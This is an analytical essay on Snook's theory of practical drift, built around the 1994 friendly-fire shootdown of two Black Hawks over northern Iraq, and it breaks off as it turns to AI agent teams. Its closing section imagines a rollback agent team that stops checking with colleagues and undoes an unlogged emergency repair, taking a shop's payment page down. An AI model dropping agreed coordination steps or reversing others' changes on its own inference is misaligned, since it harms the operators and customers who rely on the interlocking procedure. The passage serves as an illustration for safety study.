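Snook set out the process in a two-by-two matrix, with arrows circling through the four boxes to represent time. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, an undergraduate psychology thesis, describes each box. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a column in a workplace safety trade magazine, follows Snook's chapter closely and gives his names for the boxes.

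The rows show how tightly the units depend on one another at a given moment, which Snook called situational coupling. This is separate from how strictly leaders run the organisation. ISHN confuses the two when it illustrates tight coupling with command and control, and loose coupling with an organisation that allows flexibility over safety. The task force in northern Iraq had generals, written orders and courts-martial, but its helicopters and fighters hardly affected one another from week to week. The same two units can move from the loose row to the tight row within days without being reorganised.

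The columns show whether people act by a rule-based or a task-based logic. A controller following a rule-based logic hands an aircraft over to his colleague because the procedure requires it, while one following a task-based logic hands it over if doing so seems to help. According to Snook, people move back and forth between these logics depending on the context, so a unit can change columns without any change of staff or character.

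A state is stable when the logic of action suits the coupling between units. Rules suit tight coupling because one unit's action affects another at once, leaving no time to find out what the other is doing, and a shared rule settles that in advance. Judgement about the task suits loose coupling because each unit can adapt its work to its own circumstances without disrupting the others.

| State | Dependence between units | What people act by | Stable? | What moves the organisation on |
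|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | The rule | Yes | The operation starts, and most days turn out to be ordinary |
| Engineered | Loose | The rule | No | People learn which steps daily work never seems to need |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Yes | A rare event makes the units depend on one another |
| Failed | Tight | The task | No | An accident, after which managers rewrite the rules |

The cycle begins in the **designed** stage, when planners write rules for the worst case, in which everything depends on everything else, because that is when mistakes kill people. Planners also don't want investigators to trace an accident to a gap in a procedure they wrote, so they include too much rather than too little. The result is stable on paper because the imagined situation needs the rules and the imagined staff follow them.

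In the **engineered** state, the operation has started and staff follow the rules, at least for a while. ISHN suggests that they do so largely to avoid punishment. But the worst case hardly ever happens, and as people gain experience, they discover which steps seem to make no difference. Each of these steps takes time every day, and on a quiet day nobody can tell whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary. Bisbey describes the resulting strain on staff, who have to satisfy both the procedure and the job and sometimes cannot do both. An organisation may stay in this state, or in any of the other three, for years, but the daily work keeps pushing staff to drop the steps.

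**Applied.** Once people have dropped the steps, their practice suits the conditions again. Snook writes, "In short, they break the rules," but he calls them pragmatic and thinks they are responding sensibly to what they can see. Each day without trouble makes the new way of working seem more acceptable, until it has been, in a phrase that *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes from him, "legitimized through unremarkable repetition". People who are unsure how to do something ask a colleague instead of opening the manual. After enough changes of staff, nobody in the unit knows that the local practice differs from the written rule.

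Bisbey cites research on routines that makes a return to the written procedure seem unlikely. Groups settle into routines quickly, and with practice their members follow them without thinking. Bisbey also uses a distinction that the psychologist James Reason and colleagues draw between routine violations, which are habitual short cuts, and situational violations, which make up for something the organisation has failed to provide. Bisbey suggests that situational violations become routine ones if the organisation does not change. The Black Hawks' radio habit may have changed in this way, from a workaround for unsuitable equipment into standard procedure.

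"Stable" here means that nobody feels pressure to change, but a stable system can still be unsafe. Bisbey reports that R. Bruce Matthews, a member of the US board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites, warned in 2005 that uneventful periods mislead staff into mistaking stability for safety. The planners' interlocking rules still exist on paper, but some units no longer follow their part.

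**Failed.** Then something happens that requires people to follow the rules as written. Snook calls such events stochastic, meaning that their timing is a matter of chance. Units that had barely affected one another suddenly begin to, while their members are still acting according to their own tasks rather than the shared rules. The trigger need not be an emergency, though Bisbey describes it as one. On 14 April it was a visit to two towns beyond the security zone, on a morning when two fighters descended to inspect something flying low. There was no emergency until the fighter pilots mistook the visitors for enemies.

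The Engineered and Failed states are both unstable, but in different ways. Small daily burdens wear down the Engineered state over months. The Failed state lasted about eight minutes over northern Iraq, from the first report of a contact until the missiles were fired. It could have ended without a shootdown. The F-15 squadron's earlier scare with the Russian aircraft was just as sudden, but the pilots identified the aircraft in time and the units went back to working as before. In Bisbey's and ISHN's accounts of the matrix, arrows lead from Applied to Failed and on to new rules, but none leads from a near miss back to Applied. That return is probably the most common path, since the task force had several scares and only one shootdown.

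### The expectation that others follow the written procedure

When units suddenly depend on one another, each has to act on some belief about what the others are doing. According to Snook, people believe that the others are following the written procedure, although they know that they seldom follow it themselves. This false belief is central to the theory because without it, units that were out of practice with the rules might slow down and ask instead of acting quickly and confidently.

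A unit that departs from the written procedure while assuming that others follow it is making a fairly reasonable guess. Loosely coupled units seldom meet, so each sees its own practice every day but rarely anyone else's. The written procedure is then the best description it has of what the others do, and often the only one. Hardly anything happens to correct the guess while the Applied state lasts. Bisbey attributes the problem partly to teams not telling the rest of the organisation when they change their practice. Researchers on teams use "shared mental model" for a common picture of the work and of who does what. In Bisbey's account of drift, people have different pictures and each takes their own to be the common one.

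The parents with the kitchen calendar show how two such expectations can support each other. Suppose they had also agreed that the mother would phone whenever she was coming home early. She stops phoning because she can see from the calendar whether the child has had her tablet. The father stops ticking the calendar because he expects his wife to phone if she is coming home early. Each parent reasonably drops one half of the arrangement, relying on the other parent to keep the other half, and nothing goes wrong until the first evening the mother comes home early.

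Something close to this happened over Iraq. The F-15 pilots apparently did not make a habit of reporting unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, but they relied on everybody else to stay out of the zone until they had searched it. The Black Hawk crews entered before the search was finished, but they relied on the AWACS crew to tell the fighters where they were. Snook's statement that people expect others to follow rules they do not follow themselves therefore simplifies a little. Usually a unit has dropped one rule and depends on somebody else to keep a different one, so its members have no particular reason to notice the inconsistency.

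### The fighter sweep in the four states

Bisbey explains the matrix in general terms, and ISHN uses the example of an imaginary company with a new safety system. The rule that fighters must search the zone before anyone else enters is the one from the accident that shows most clearly how the states work and where they fit badly.

In the Designed state, planners prepare for Iraqi jets across the border. They send the F-15s in first to sweep the area and tell everyone else to wait. The rule protects slow aircraft from the enemy and also lets the fighter pilots infer that any aircraft they meet on the sweep is not friendly.

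In the Engineered state, the Black Hawks wait at Diyarbakir until the sweep is over. Nearly every morning, the wait protects them from no actual threat, because Iraqi aircraft hardly ever enter the zone, and it delays supplies that the people at Zakhu need.

In the Applied state, the helicopters leave when they have something to carry. AWACS crews get used to seeing them in the zone early and come to think that the rule does not cover helicopters. The fighters fly far above, so F-15 pilots don't find out that friendly helicopters are below them.

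The Failed state began on 14 April, when the helicopters had flown on from Zakhu into the mountains and the F-15s detected a low, slow contact during their sweep. The pilots concluded from the rule that the contact could not be friendly, which was a valid inference from a false premise.

The story fits the matrix well, but two parts of it are doubtful. The record does not show that the helicopter detachment ever waited for the sweep, and if it never followed the rule, it cannot have drifted away from it. If Leveson and colleagues are right about an official exception, somebody changed the rule on purpose and failed to tell one of the units that relied on it, which is more a breakdown in communication than a slow uncoupling. The result that morning was the same either way, but a commander who wants to stop drift has to watch what people do, while one whose units are not hearing about exceptions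 needs a better way of announcing them.

The other difficulty with the matrix is that the F-15 pilots never left the rule-based column, at least for this rule. They flew the sweep as written and drew the conclusion the rule entitled them to draw. The matrix puts the whole organisation in one box at a time, but the sweep became dangerous because the fighter pilots were acting by the rule while the helicopter crews were acting by the task. For an interlocking rule, it seems better to ask which column each unit is in. Snook's point about expectations implies this, because a unit that trusts others to follow the procedure is, to that extent, still relying on the rule.

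### After a failure, tighter rules

The cycle starts again after an accident. Snook drew a dotted arrow from the Failed state back to a new Designed state, in which managers write new rules to prevent a repeat. Because they are under pressure to act and have just seen a worst case, they tend to write rules for that case. An article on practical drift from the Flight Safety Foundation describes the same reaction. It pictures a scale with strict compliance at the left end and a needle that moves gradually to the right as practice departs from the written procedure. After an accident, the needle quickly jumps from the far right to the far left. The article's example is a Continental Express flight that crashed in Texas in 1991, killing everyone aboard.

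The scale usefully describes one group's behaviour, but it leaves out coupling, which is half of Snook's theory. It suggests that danger depends on how far a crew has moved from written procedure. In the matrix, a crew can be far from procedure for years without harm, and a small departure can kill people if another unit happens to be relying on that step.

Snook thought that tighter rules would make things worse in the long run. ISHN quotes him as saying that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift". His argument follows from the Engineered state, where planners who have just seen a disaster add steps to prevent the next one. These steps widen the gap between what the rules require and what an ordinary day needs, and that gap led people to stop following the rules the first time. *Rasmussen and practical drift* lists the same process among the causes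 of drift. Every inquiry adds a check, procedures grow long, and often nobody tells the frontline staff what the check is for.

Not every correction widens the gap, however, as the changes made after the shootdown illustrate. The new spoken check of Mode IV adds a step to every flight, and on nearly every flight the answer will be yes. Snook's theory predicts that crews would eventually rush the check, assume the answer or skip it. The white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades require no action on an ordinary day, so there is no step for crews to drop. Listing helicopter flight times on the Air Tasking Order falls between the two, because somebody has to supply the times every day, and the pilots who benefit work in a different unit. One could test the theory by checking after two or three years which changes had survived.

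By the same reasoning, ISHN advises people who write rules to stop trying to imagine the worst case at their desks, watch how people do the work and ask them for help with the procedure. This would probably produce rules that people keep, but the fighter sweep shows a limit. Helicopter crews, if asked, would have said that the sweep was a nuisance, and for their own work they would have been right. The people who needed them to wait flew from a different base, and whoever wrote the rule would have had to ask them too.

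### Practical drift and the normalization of deviance

Practical drift is easy to confuse with a better-known idea, Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the space shuttle Challenger. The O-rings that sealed the shuttle's rocket boosters had come back damaged from fourteen of the programme's twenty-four earlier flights. Because none of those flights ended in disaster, managers kept signing waivers, until the seals failed completely on an unusually cold day in 1986. Vaughan found that people at NASA had become so used to the damage that they no longer saw it as a departure from their own safety rules.

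In Vaughan's case, people in one organisation discussed the same warning signs at length, flight after flight, and gradually changed their minds about what the signs meant. In Snook's case, several groups adapted separately, and a group may have had no warning to reinterpret. When a Black Hawk flew to Zakhu before the sweep and came back safely, the trip was a success for the helicopter detachment and left no evidence of danger comparable to a scorched seal.

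An investigator who suspects that a group has normalized a deviance can use the group's own records to compare what it accepts now with what its standards once allowed. This is not enough to find practical drift, because each unit's records may show only sensible adjustments. The investigator has to compare two units' practices and check whether either depends on a step that the other no longer takes.

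The contrast is less clear in the shootdown itself. There were warnings, such as the radar locks on Black Hawks and the Russian flight, though they came up at different meetings. Within any one unit, the way repetition makes a local practice respectable also looks much like what Vaughan described. *Rasmussen and practical drift* treats the two ideas as closely related and practical drift as the more general. That seems right about the habit of departing from procedure, but the part of Snook's theory that explains the deaths needs at least two units, while Vaughan's idea can describe a single group. The term "normalization of deviance" has since been applied to many kinds of work. Sedlar, Irwin and Martin (2023) saw a need for a systematic review partly to find out whether writers on different high-risk industries use the term for the same theory.

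### What "nobody decided" claims

Practical drift involves deliberate deviations, so the common summary that nobody decided to deviate is false if taken literally. AWACS controllers chose to leave helicopters with the enroute controller, and Black Hawk pilots chose to stay on his frequency. Snook himself says that pragmatic people break the rules, and people can hardly do that for years by accident. Bisbey defines practical drift as an "unintentional" adaptation, which is misleading unless one says what nobody intended.

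People chose each local change, usually for a reason that made sense where they worked, but nobody intended the combined result. Nobody approved a system in which helicopters entered first, fighter pilots assumed that they had not, and the controller who talked to the fighter pilots did not handle the helicopters. *Rasmussen and practical drift* similarly distinguishes drift from creeping normality, in which somebody pursues an end that they know others would resist, by steps too small for the others to notice. The steps in drift may be equally small, but nobody has the end in mind.

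The claim covers people who knowingly departed from a rule as well as people who did not realize they were departing from one. The AWACS officers who thought that the sweep did not apply to helicopters believed they were following the rule, and the Black Hawk pilots had never learned that the zone had its own IFF code. The theory does not need to distinguish these cases, because the effect on the other units is the same.

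People may still be to blame, because a person can be at fault for a local choice without having chosen the result. Drift alone may not explain breaches of the rule that pilots report unidentified aircraft, because headquarters had insisted on the rule only a week before the shootdown. It may also have been possible to see the problem beforehand, since the task force commander might have noticed what was missing if he had sat through an F-15 briefing as well as the F-16 ones. The claim that nobody chose the result would be wrong if somebody had known about all the local practices, understood how they fitted together and let them continue. The investigators talked to well over a hundred people and did not report finding anyone who had.

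## Other analyses of the same accident, and objections to the idea of drift

Nancy Leveson, an engineer, studied Snook's book and much the same record he used, but she approached the accident differently. In her model, an accident happens when an organisation fails to keep its own operations within safe limits. The basic unit of analysis is the constraint, a condition that must hold to keep people from getting hurt. For each level of the organisation, the analyst asks who had to enforce which constraint and what stopped them. In 2002, Leveson and colleagues applied the model to the shootdown, and she later published a longer version of the analysis in *Engineering a Safer World*.

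### Safety as a matter of control

For the aircraft and their weapons, the constraint was that nobody fired at a friendly aircraft. The pilots had to know who was in the zone and whether they should be there, and the AWACS crew had to keep the pilots from mistaking one aircraft for another. Two of the constraints that headquarters had to enforce bear on drift. Procedures had to be consistent, or at least complementary, for everyone who flew in the zone. Somebody also had to check that units adapting their work to local conditions stayed within safe limits. According to Leveson and colleagues, headquarters had no formal way to check this.

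At each level the analysts look for the same kinds of flaw, such as a bad procedure, a false picture of the situation or a missing report. One unusual flaw they found was a delay in the controllers. Over Iraq, the F-15 pilots acted faster than the officers above them could give instructions, whereas engineers expect delays in the thing being controlled, such as a boiler that takes minutes to respond to a valve.

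Leveson calls what went wrong over the years asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The Army and the Air Force modernised their radios separately and ended up with largely incompatible sets. The task force reorganised in September 1991 but kept its old plan. The computer tape that Boeing supplied for the AWACS crew's simulator session contained rules of engagement much stricter than those in force and no Mode I codes.

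No unit slowly abandoned a written procedure in any of these three cases. Asynchronous evolution is a broader idea than practical drift, and it fits some of the evidence better. One of the two helicopters carried the same model of anti-jamming radio as the fighters, but Leveson reports that the air component refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it with other aircraft because not all the Army's helicopters had such radios. She also says that the Black Hawk pilots had been told not to change frequency, and concludes that they correctly followed their procedures. On that reading, the pilots stayed on one frequency because of a bad order rather than a local practice.

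But the wider idea explains less, because it describes parts of an organisation getting out of step without saying why this happens or why the people involved fail to notice. To explain that, Leveson relies on something close to Snook's account. She and her colleagues write that even when everyone's role is clear at the start, units are very likely to create problems by adapting to more efficient procedures. They say that keeping helicopters with the enroute controller was safe until the day the helicopters stayed longer and flew deeper into Iraq than usual.

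### Where Leveson and Snook disagree

One of the best illustrations of Snook's theory comes from Leveson's book. The operation used code names for places, called Delta Points, so that an enemy listening to the radio could not work out where the helicopters were going. When the Black Hawk pilots reported that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", they assumed the controllers were using the same system. The enroute controller did not know either name and found the card that explained them only after the shootdown, in another section of the aircraft. At the senior director's court-martial, his defence could not find a single AWACS crew member at the home base in Oklahoma who had ever used Delta Points. The helicopter crews were following a rule that worked only if the AWACS crews followed it too, and they had no way of knowing that the AWACS crews did not. The example may not show drift,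 however, because AWACS crews may never have used the system in the first place.

The clearest dispute concerns the hand-over. When the AWACS reached its station, technicians found that the enroute controller's console was not working, so he moved from his usual seat beside the zone controller to a spare one behind the senior director. Snook thought this explained why the zone controller did not know about the Black Hawks. Leveson objects that enroute controllers did not hand over the helicopters on ordinary days either, when the two sat side by side. She grants that they may have talked more about traffic on those days, but says the enroute controller could not have told his colleague where the helicopters were, because he believed they were still near the border.

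Leveson is right about the hand-over, but her last point is weaker. The zone controller did not need an exact position. Knowing only that two Black Hawks were somewhere in northern Iraq would have given him a reason to say so when the F-15 pilots reported something low and slow. The broken console may have deprived the crew of a casual remark of that kind, though nobody can show that anyone would have made it.

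Her correction also helps Snook's theory, because by drift he meant something like a long-standing habit of leaving helicopters where they were, not a console that was broken on one morning. *Command in Air War* (Kometer 2005), a doctoral thesis by a US Air Force officer, includes that habit in its summary of Snook's own examples of drift. Snook seems to have used the console to explain the crew's behaviour and the habit to explain the organisation's, and only the first explanation is in doubt.

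Snook and Leveson differ in a similar way over the crew's training. Snook emphasized that the crew had never trained together. In 2002 Leveson and colleagues accepted this as a possible reason for the poor coordination, but in her later book Leveson finds it unconvincing and blames the lack of guidance from above. She argues that experienced controllers and even the instructors were just as confused about helicopters. One controller testified that an instructor had told the crew on arrival, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." A crew that had trained together for months would have heard the same advice.

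The AWACS crews may have had written guidance. Snook wrote that they had no written procedures for controlling helicopters. But Joan Piper, the mother of one of the officers killed, quotes an instruction in an AWACS manual to record a helicopter's position in Iraq every two minutes, in a special log book, because crews so often lost radar contact. The public parts of the accident report do not resolve the disagreement. If Piper is right, the crews had drifted away from a written procedure, but if Snook is right, they had filled a gap as best they could, and his own definition of drift does not strictly apply to them.

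The analyses also differ on how much anyone can do about the problem. Snook's cycle is rather gloomy, since new rules widen the gap that made people drop the old ones. Charles Perrow's theory, on which Snook built, is gloomier still, holding that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled because each new safeguard adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that it is mainly redundancy, meaning spare parts and duplicate checks, that adds complexity, and that designers can also reduce the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because it keeps aircraft well apart, divides the sky into sectors, and limits and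 controls the hand-over between sectors.

Operation Provide Comfort had a hand-over between controllers too, and crews skipped it for helicopters. It also kept fighters high and helicopters low. Piper quotes the task force commander's testimony that on 14 April fighters had to stay above 10,000 feet unless he approved an exception. None of the other accounts mentions that the pilots broke this limit, and nobody investigated whether they knew of it. The example still shows a weakness in the advice to decouple, because separation that depends on a rule lasts only as long as people follow the rule. Two pilots ended the separation in about a minute by flying down to look.

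### How much the pilots' own conduct explains

A simpler explanation of the shootdown is that two pilots did their job badly. Leveson will not say why, because she thinks nobody can know another person's motives, especially when that person could go to prison, but her book lists many errors. The helicopters had covered less than fourteen miles since the F-15s first detected them and were flying away from the security zone that the operation protected. Even a real Hind, the helicopter the pilots thought they saw, would have been almost no threat to an F-15. The lead pilot assumed that the Hinds were Iraqi, although coalition member Turkey also flew Hinds. The officer who ran the weekly squadron meetings said, "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong," and testified that he had warned pilots every week that an unknown helicopter was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations.

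Drift explains the pilots' failure to report to the Airborne Command Element less well than it explains the other breaches, because headquarters had repeated that rule aloud a week earlier. Their squadron had also identified the Russian aircraft in time, although headquarters had given it no warning then either.

The best reply is to ask what would have happened if the lead pilot had made the call. The officer he should have called presumed that the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone. He had a radar screen but testified that he did not understand its symbols: "I have no idea what those little blips mean." The Mission Director on the ground depended on the picture that the AWACS sent him, and the crew had removed the helicopters from it. So the call would not have reached anyone who knew whose helicopters they were. But it would have gained some time, and that might well have been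 enough. The officer said that his usual practice was to have the AWACS crew find out whose aircraft it was, and by then the crew's equipment was picking up the helicopters' friendly replies.

The pilots' haste does not explain their false belief about who was in the zone. Leveson suggests that they simply believed what they were told. The written rules and the day's flow sheet put them first into the zone, and the sheet of last-minute changes did not mention helicopters. After starting his engines, the lead pilot radioed the Mission Director, who had no new information for him. He checked in with the Airborne Command Element just before entering the zone and heard nothing about helicopters then either. When he reported that he was on station, the AWACS crew would normally have described the other aircraft in the area. They did not, although the Black Hawks had called them three times that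 morning.

Failures of coordination, some of them due to drift, therefore explain why two fighter pilots met two helicopters that nobody had told them about, and the pilots' conduct explains why 26 people died. Snook's theory explains little of that conduct, and it would be a mistake to treat every broken rule as drift. But the coordination failures still matter a good deal. F-15 pilots changed over every six to eight weeks, so if the failures continued, a hasty pilot would sooner or later meet helicopters he hadn't been told about.

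### Pressure or quiet days

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described "drift to danger" in 1997, before Snook's account of drift, and his account is better known in industrial safety. *Rasmussen and practical drift* explains his model as a space with three boundaries. An organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, has more work than its staff and equipment can bear at the second, and has accidents past the third. Managers notice the first boundary in the accounts and look for cheaper ways of working, while staff feel the second as physical strain and look for easier ones. Both searches push the organisation towards the third, the safety boundary, which people usually cannot detect. That boundary can also move, for example when new equipment arrives. Unless safety staff or a regulator push back, drift continues until an accident shows where the boundary was.

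The cruise ship *Costa Concordia* illustrates the model, though not perfectly. Captains of the company's ships used to sail close to the island of Giglio to salute the inhabitants with the foghorn. According to a criminal complaint, the directors promoted these salutes as a form of marketing. In 2012 one ship came too close and 32 people died. Commercial advantage drew the ships towards the shore, and earlier salutes gave no sign of how little room was left. (The captain left his course on purpose, so on the night itself there was nothing gradual about it.)

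The shore was dangerous to that ship whatever any other unit did, and this is the main difference from Snook's theory. In Rasmussen's model, work drifts towards less cost, less effort and more danger, whereas Snook's units drift away from one another and the direction hardly matters. For example, the AWACS crew thought that removing the helicopter symbol from their screens was the more careful choice, but it still did harm. Rasmussen's pressures do not explain a change like that, but Snook's theory allows for it, because a careful adjustment is as bad as a lazy one if somebody was relying on the old way.

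The two theories also differ on when to expect drift. Rasmussen thinks organisations drift because they are under pressure, whereas Snook thinks they drift because most days are quiet and the precautions look pointless. In both theories, people drop steps partly to save effort, so *The Anatomy of Drift*, an unsigned summary from the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, oversimplifies when it presents the difference as one between outside pressure and adaptation inside the organisation.

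The record from Iraq contains both conditions. Leveson describes a military with shrinking budgets and a growing number of operations, in which AWACS crews spent 166 days a year on temporary duty. The 14 April crew missed its second simulator session because of another exercise. But four aircraft were over the zone that morning, and AWACS crews train to follow hundreds, so nobody was too busy to hand over two helicopters. More money and time might have improved the crew's training, as Rasmussen's model implies, but the crew still would not have learned that other units depended on the hand-over.

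### Drift in later air campaigns

Kometer used Snook's idea to study how commanders controlled air power in four campaigns, from the 1991 Gulf War to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He focused on the air operations centre, the headquarters that collects information about a campaign and plans its air strikes. Over those years, such centres began to take part in attacks already under way. One person might find a target, another work out its coordinates and a third drop the bomb, often from different places. Kometer thought this gave people more ways to do the same job and so more opportunity to improvise. He argued that people depart from procedure when their work is loosely connected, and that when events suddenly make them depend on each other, they no longer work as one system.

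His main example is Afghanistan. A controller on the ground who calls in an air strike normally reads the pilot a briefing of nine lines. The first three give the starting point, heading and distance for the approach. Special forces controllers usually left those lines out, for good reasons. The bombs steered themselves to coordinates, so the pilot did not need to see the target. There were seldom enough aircraft to get in each other's way, and the targets were often far from friendly troops.

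Operation Anaconda followed in 2002, with many aircraft in a small area and friendly troops close to the enemy. During the fight for the mountain Takur Ghar, a gunship crew tried to help rescue a man who had fallen from a helicopter. Two special operations headquarters claimed authority over the mission. One cleared the gunship to fire on the landing zone, but the crew refused because they could not tell friends from enemies there. An AWACS crew kept trying to move the gunship away so that two bombers could hit a target from the day's plan. Meanwhile, the gunship crew could not reach the helicopters bringing reinforcements to warn them away from the landing zone, and the enemy shot one down.

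This is a less convincing case of drift than Kometer suggests. None of these problems came from the missing three lines. Much of the confusion came from a command structure that senior officers had deliberately set up, with separate chains for special and regular forces. Kometer blames both that structure and the improvised air support arrangements, and he admits that nobody can know whether standard arrangements would have changed the outcome. The episode does show how quickly loosely coupled units can become tightly coupled, and how badly they may cope when that happens.

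Kometer also noticed a motive that neither Rasmussen nor Snook puts at the centre, the wish of skilled people to contribute when their job has shrunk. In Iraq in 2003, some F-16 pilots without assigned targets went looking for work and got coordinates by radio from troops on the ground. Their initiative may have helped the ground forces reach Baghdad quickly. Kometer compares them with the F-15 pilots of 1994, who were also keen to contribute.

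### Objections to the idea of drift

Some writers on safety doubt that drift explains much. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Sidney Dekker's objection about hindsight from a 2004 book: "Maintaining safety outcomes may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are." Investigators look back from an accident and find broken rules. They would also have found broken rules if they had looked back from an uneventful day, but nobody investigates those.

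The shootdown inquiry made this mistake when the Board's president blamed the Black Hawks' IFF code, which had also been wrong on many uneventful flights. The official count of about 130 mistakes probably includes others that were made on flights that ended safely.

*Rasmussen and practical drift* answers that broken procedures are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in how people see risk and deal with one another. This makes the idea so broad that it is hard to say what would not count as drift. Snook's theory itself offers a better reply. It predicts that most deviations will be harmless because no other unit is relying on the missing step at the time. Dekker's point therefore does not refute the theory, but it does mean that an investigator who blames a particular deviation has to show who depended on the missing step. The wrong IFF code does not meet that standard, but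 the unused Delta Points do, because the pilots' report of where they were going meant nothing to the controller who received it.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, grants that the situation may drift when people vary how they work, but objects that this is "normally a drift to success", as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Kometer's evidence from Afghanistan supports him. The shortened briefing helped special forces and aircraft work together, which Kometer thinks was important in overthrowing the Taliban so quickly. In northern Iraq, the F-16 squadron that obtained the helicopter schedules for itself also went beyond the normal procedure and was safer as a result.

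Most adaptations probably are improvements, as Hollnagel says, at least for the people who make them. But people learn from their own experience. The F-16 pilots sometimes met helicopters at low altitude, so they learned to ask about them. The AWACS controllers learned to expect no harm from skipping a hand-over, because they had never seen any. A unit that skips a step protecting another unit doesn't learn that the step matters until the two units meet.

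Success in one place can also hide a problem in another. The F-16 squadron's schedules, for example, kept the task force commander from noticing that the F-15 squadron had none. Leveson and colleagues argue more generally that local adaptations concealed poor control from above for three years by making up for it.

The hardest objection to answer is that Snook built his theory on one case. A close study of one case can show that a mechanism is possible and how it works, but not how common it is or how often the same conditions occur without an accident. Adding more accidents does not solve this problem. Bisbey opens her thesis with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 as further examples of practical drift, but people studied these cases because they ended in disaster.

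Even among failures, the sample is skewed toward accidents in places where nobody expected deaths, because the detailed records a researcher needs to find drift tend to come from there. Kometer points out that whether a loss stops an operation depends on what the public will accept. In 1991 a faulty American missile killed eleven US Marines near the Saudi town of Khafji, and the air campaign continued without a break. Three years later, the loss of two helicopters in an operation that was supposed to be peaceful led to two years of investigations.

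In a 2014 undergraduate thesis, Bisbey reported that practical drift had so far lacked direct empirical research, and that everything known about it came from responses to accidents. She did not test the theory either, but built a model from a literature review, basing it on a model of how teams adapt that her supervisor, Eduardo Salas, had helped to develop. In her model, a mismatch between what the rules require and what the work requires leads to harmful violations through three things that researchers on teams already study: whether members have the same picture of the work, whether they know what is going on around them, and how well they coordinate. An error then widens the mismatch and the process starts again. Bisbey offered these links as propositions for others to test.

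A test that met Dekker's objection would have to begin before anything went wrong. Researchers could choose pairs of units whose rules depend on each other, record which units still follow them, and ask each unit what it believes the other is doing. They could then count near misses as the pairs went through sudden changes in the work. Snook's theory predicts more near misses in pairs where one unit has stopped following the rules and the other hasn't noticed than in pairs where both have stopped and each knows the other has, even though the second kind of pair breaks more rules.

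## What the mechanism requires, and whether AI agent teams meet the conditions

Anyone who wants to look for practical drift before an accident, among pilots or among AI agents, needs to know which conditions produce it. Snook did not list any, but his theory and the record of the shootdown imply six:

1. Units can change their own practice.
2. Some rules interlock.
3. Daily work rewards the local change.
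4. Feedback on the change stays inside the unit that made it.
5. The units rarely need the interlock.
6. When they do need it, each unit predicts the others from the written procedure.

The six conditions do not include boredom, fatigue, pride or the wish to shoot something down, although accounts of the shootdown or of drift in general mention all four. If the mechanism also requires them, agent teams are probably safe from it, but if the six conditions are enough, the risk depends on how people design the teams.

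### An urgent fix at night

Suppose an online shop has two agent teams. The deployment team puts new software and settings on the shop's servers. The rollback team looks for faults there and fixes them by restoring the last approved state. The written procedure requires the deployment team to enter every change in a shared log before making it, and the rollback team to ask the deployment team before undoing an unlogged change.

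The deployment team makes about sixty small changes a day. Sometimes a task fails because the log does not respond in time. After one such failure, an agent writes in the team's notes that a single entry at six in the evening can cover the whole day. Fewer tasks fail. Nobody complains, because the rollback team does its checks at two in the morning, when the log is complete.

The rollback team finds a few unlogged changes each week and asks about them. They always turn out to be mistakes, such as a half-finished installation or a setting left over from a test. After thirty of these, an agent notes that an unlogged change is an error and that the team can undo it at once. The team then removes faults sooner.

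Some months later, the shop's payment page fails at 1:40 in the morning. The deployment team repairs it within ten minutes and leaves the log entry for the evening. At two o'clock the rollback team finds an unlogged change and undoes it, and customers cannot pay until somebody notices. Neither team's new habit would have done harm alone. If the rollback team had still been asking about unlogged changes, it would have learned that the repair was deliberate. If the deployment team had still been logging each change in advance, the rollback team would have found the repair in the log.

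| Step | Agent teams | Northern Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking rule | Log a change before making it | Nobody enters the zone before the fighters have searched it |
| One unit's local practice | A single log entry at 18:00 | Black Hawks flew to Zakhu before the search |
| Why nothing happened for months | Changes by day, checks by night | Helicopters stayed low and near the border, F-15s stayed high |
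| The other unit's inference | An unlogged change is an error | An aircraft met during the search is not friendly |
| The question nobody asked | A message to the deployment team | A report to the Airborne Command Element |
| The rare event | A repair at 01:40 | A flight to Irbil, and fighters that came down to look |
| Result | The payment page fails again | 26 deaths |

The two cases do not match exactly. The rollback team's inference is probably more convincing because it comes from months of experience, whereas the F-15 pilots drew theirs from the written rule. The deployment team can also repeat the repair.

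Real software has failed in much the same way. Reddit, the online forum, went down for over an hour on 11 August 2016, as The Register (2016) reported. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a summary of the site's own report, engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, the system that supplied information about the health of the servers. Beforehand, they had switched off by hand the autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers and depends on that information. The package manager, another program, detected the manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler started again, read half-moved data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds. (The Register's article has the engineers switching off ZooKeeper itself.)

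A checking program did similar damage at Facebook. According to Facebook (2010), the program replaced invalid settings with good ones from a master copy. When engineers changed the master copy to a value the program treated as invalid, every client tried to repair it at once, causing the company's worst outage in over four years.

The two outages show that the last step in the shop's story does not need a bored or hurried person, though neither was practical drift, since nobody had slowly abandoned a procedure. O'Reilly's *Governor*, a section of a book on running software, recalls the Reddit outage and then says, "Automation has no judgment." A language model can use more information than a package manager, and it could infer that a change made minutes after the payment page failed was probably a repair. This is the best reason to doubt that the shop's agents would behave as described, although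 the F-15 pilots also had judgement and still shot down the Black Hawks.

### Whether agents meet each condition, and what would remove it

**Changing one's own practice.** People can always change how they work, whatever rules headquarters writes. Whether an AI agent can make lasting changes depends on its operator. An agent with fixed standing instructions may still depart from them during a long task, because agents can lose important context as an interaction grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes this loss of context as one cause of failed communication between agents. But the departures add up only if the agent can write them into its notes.

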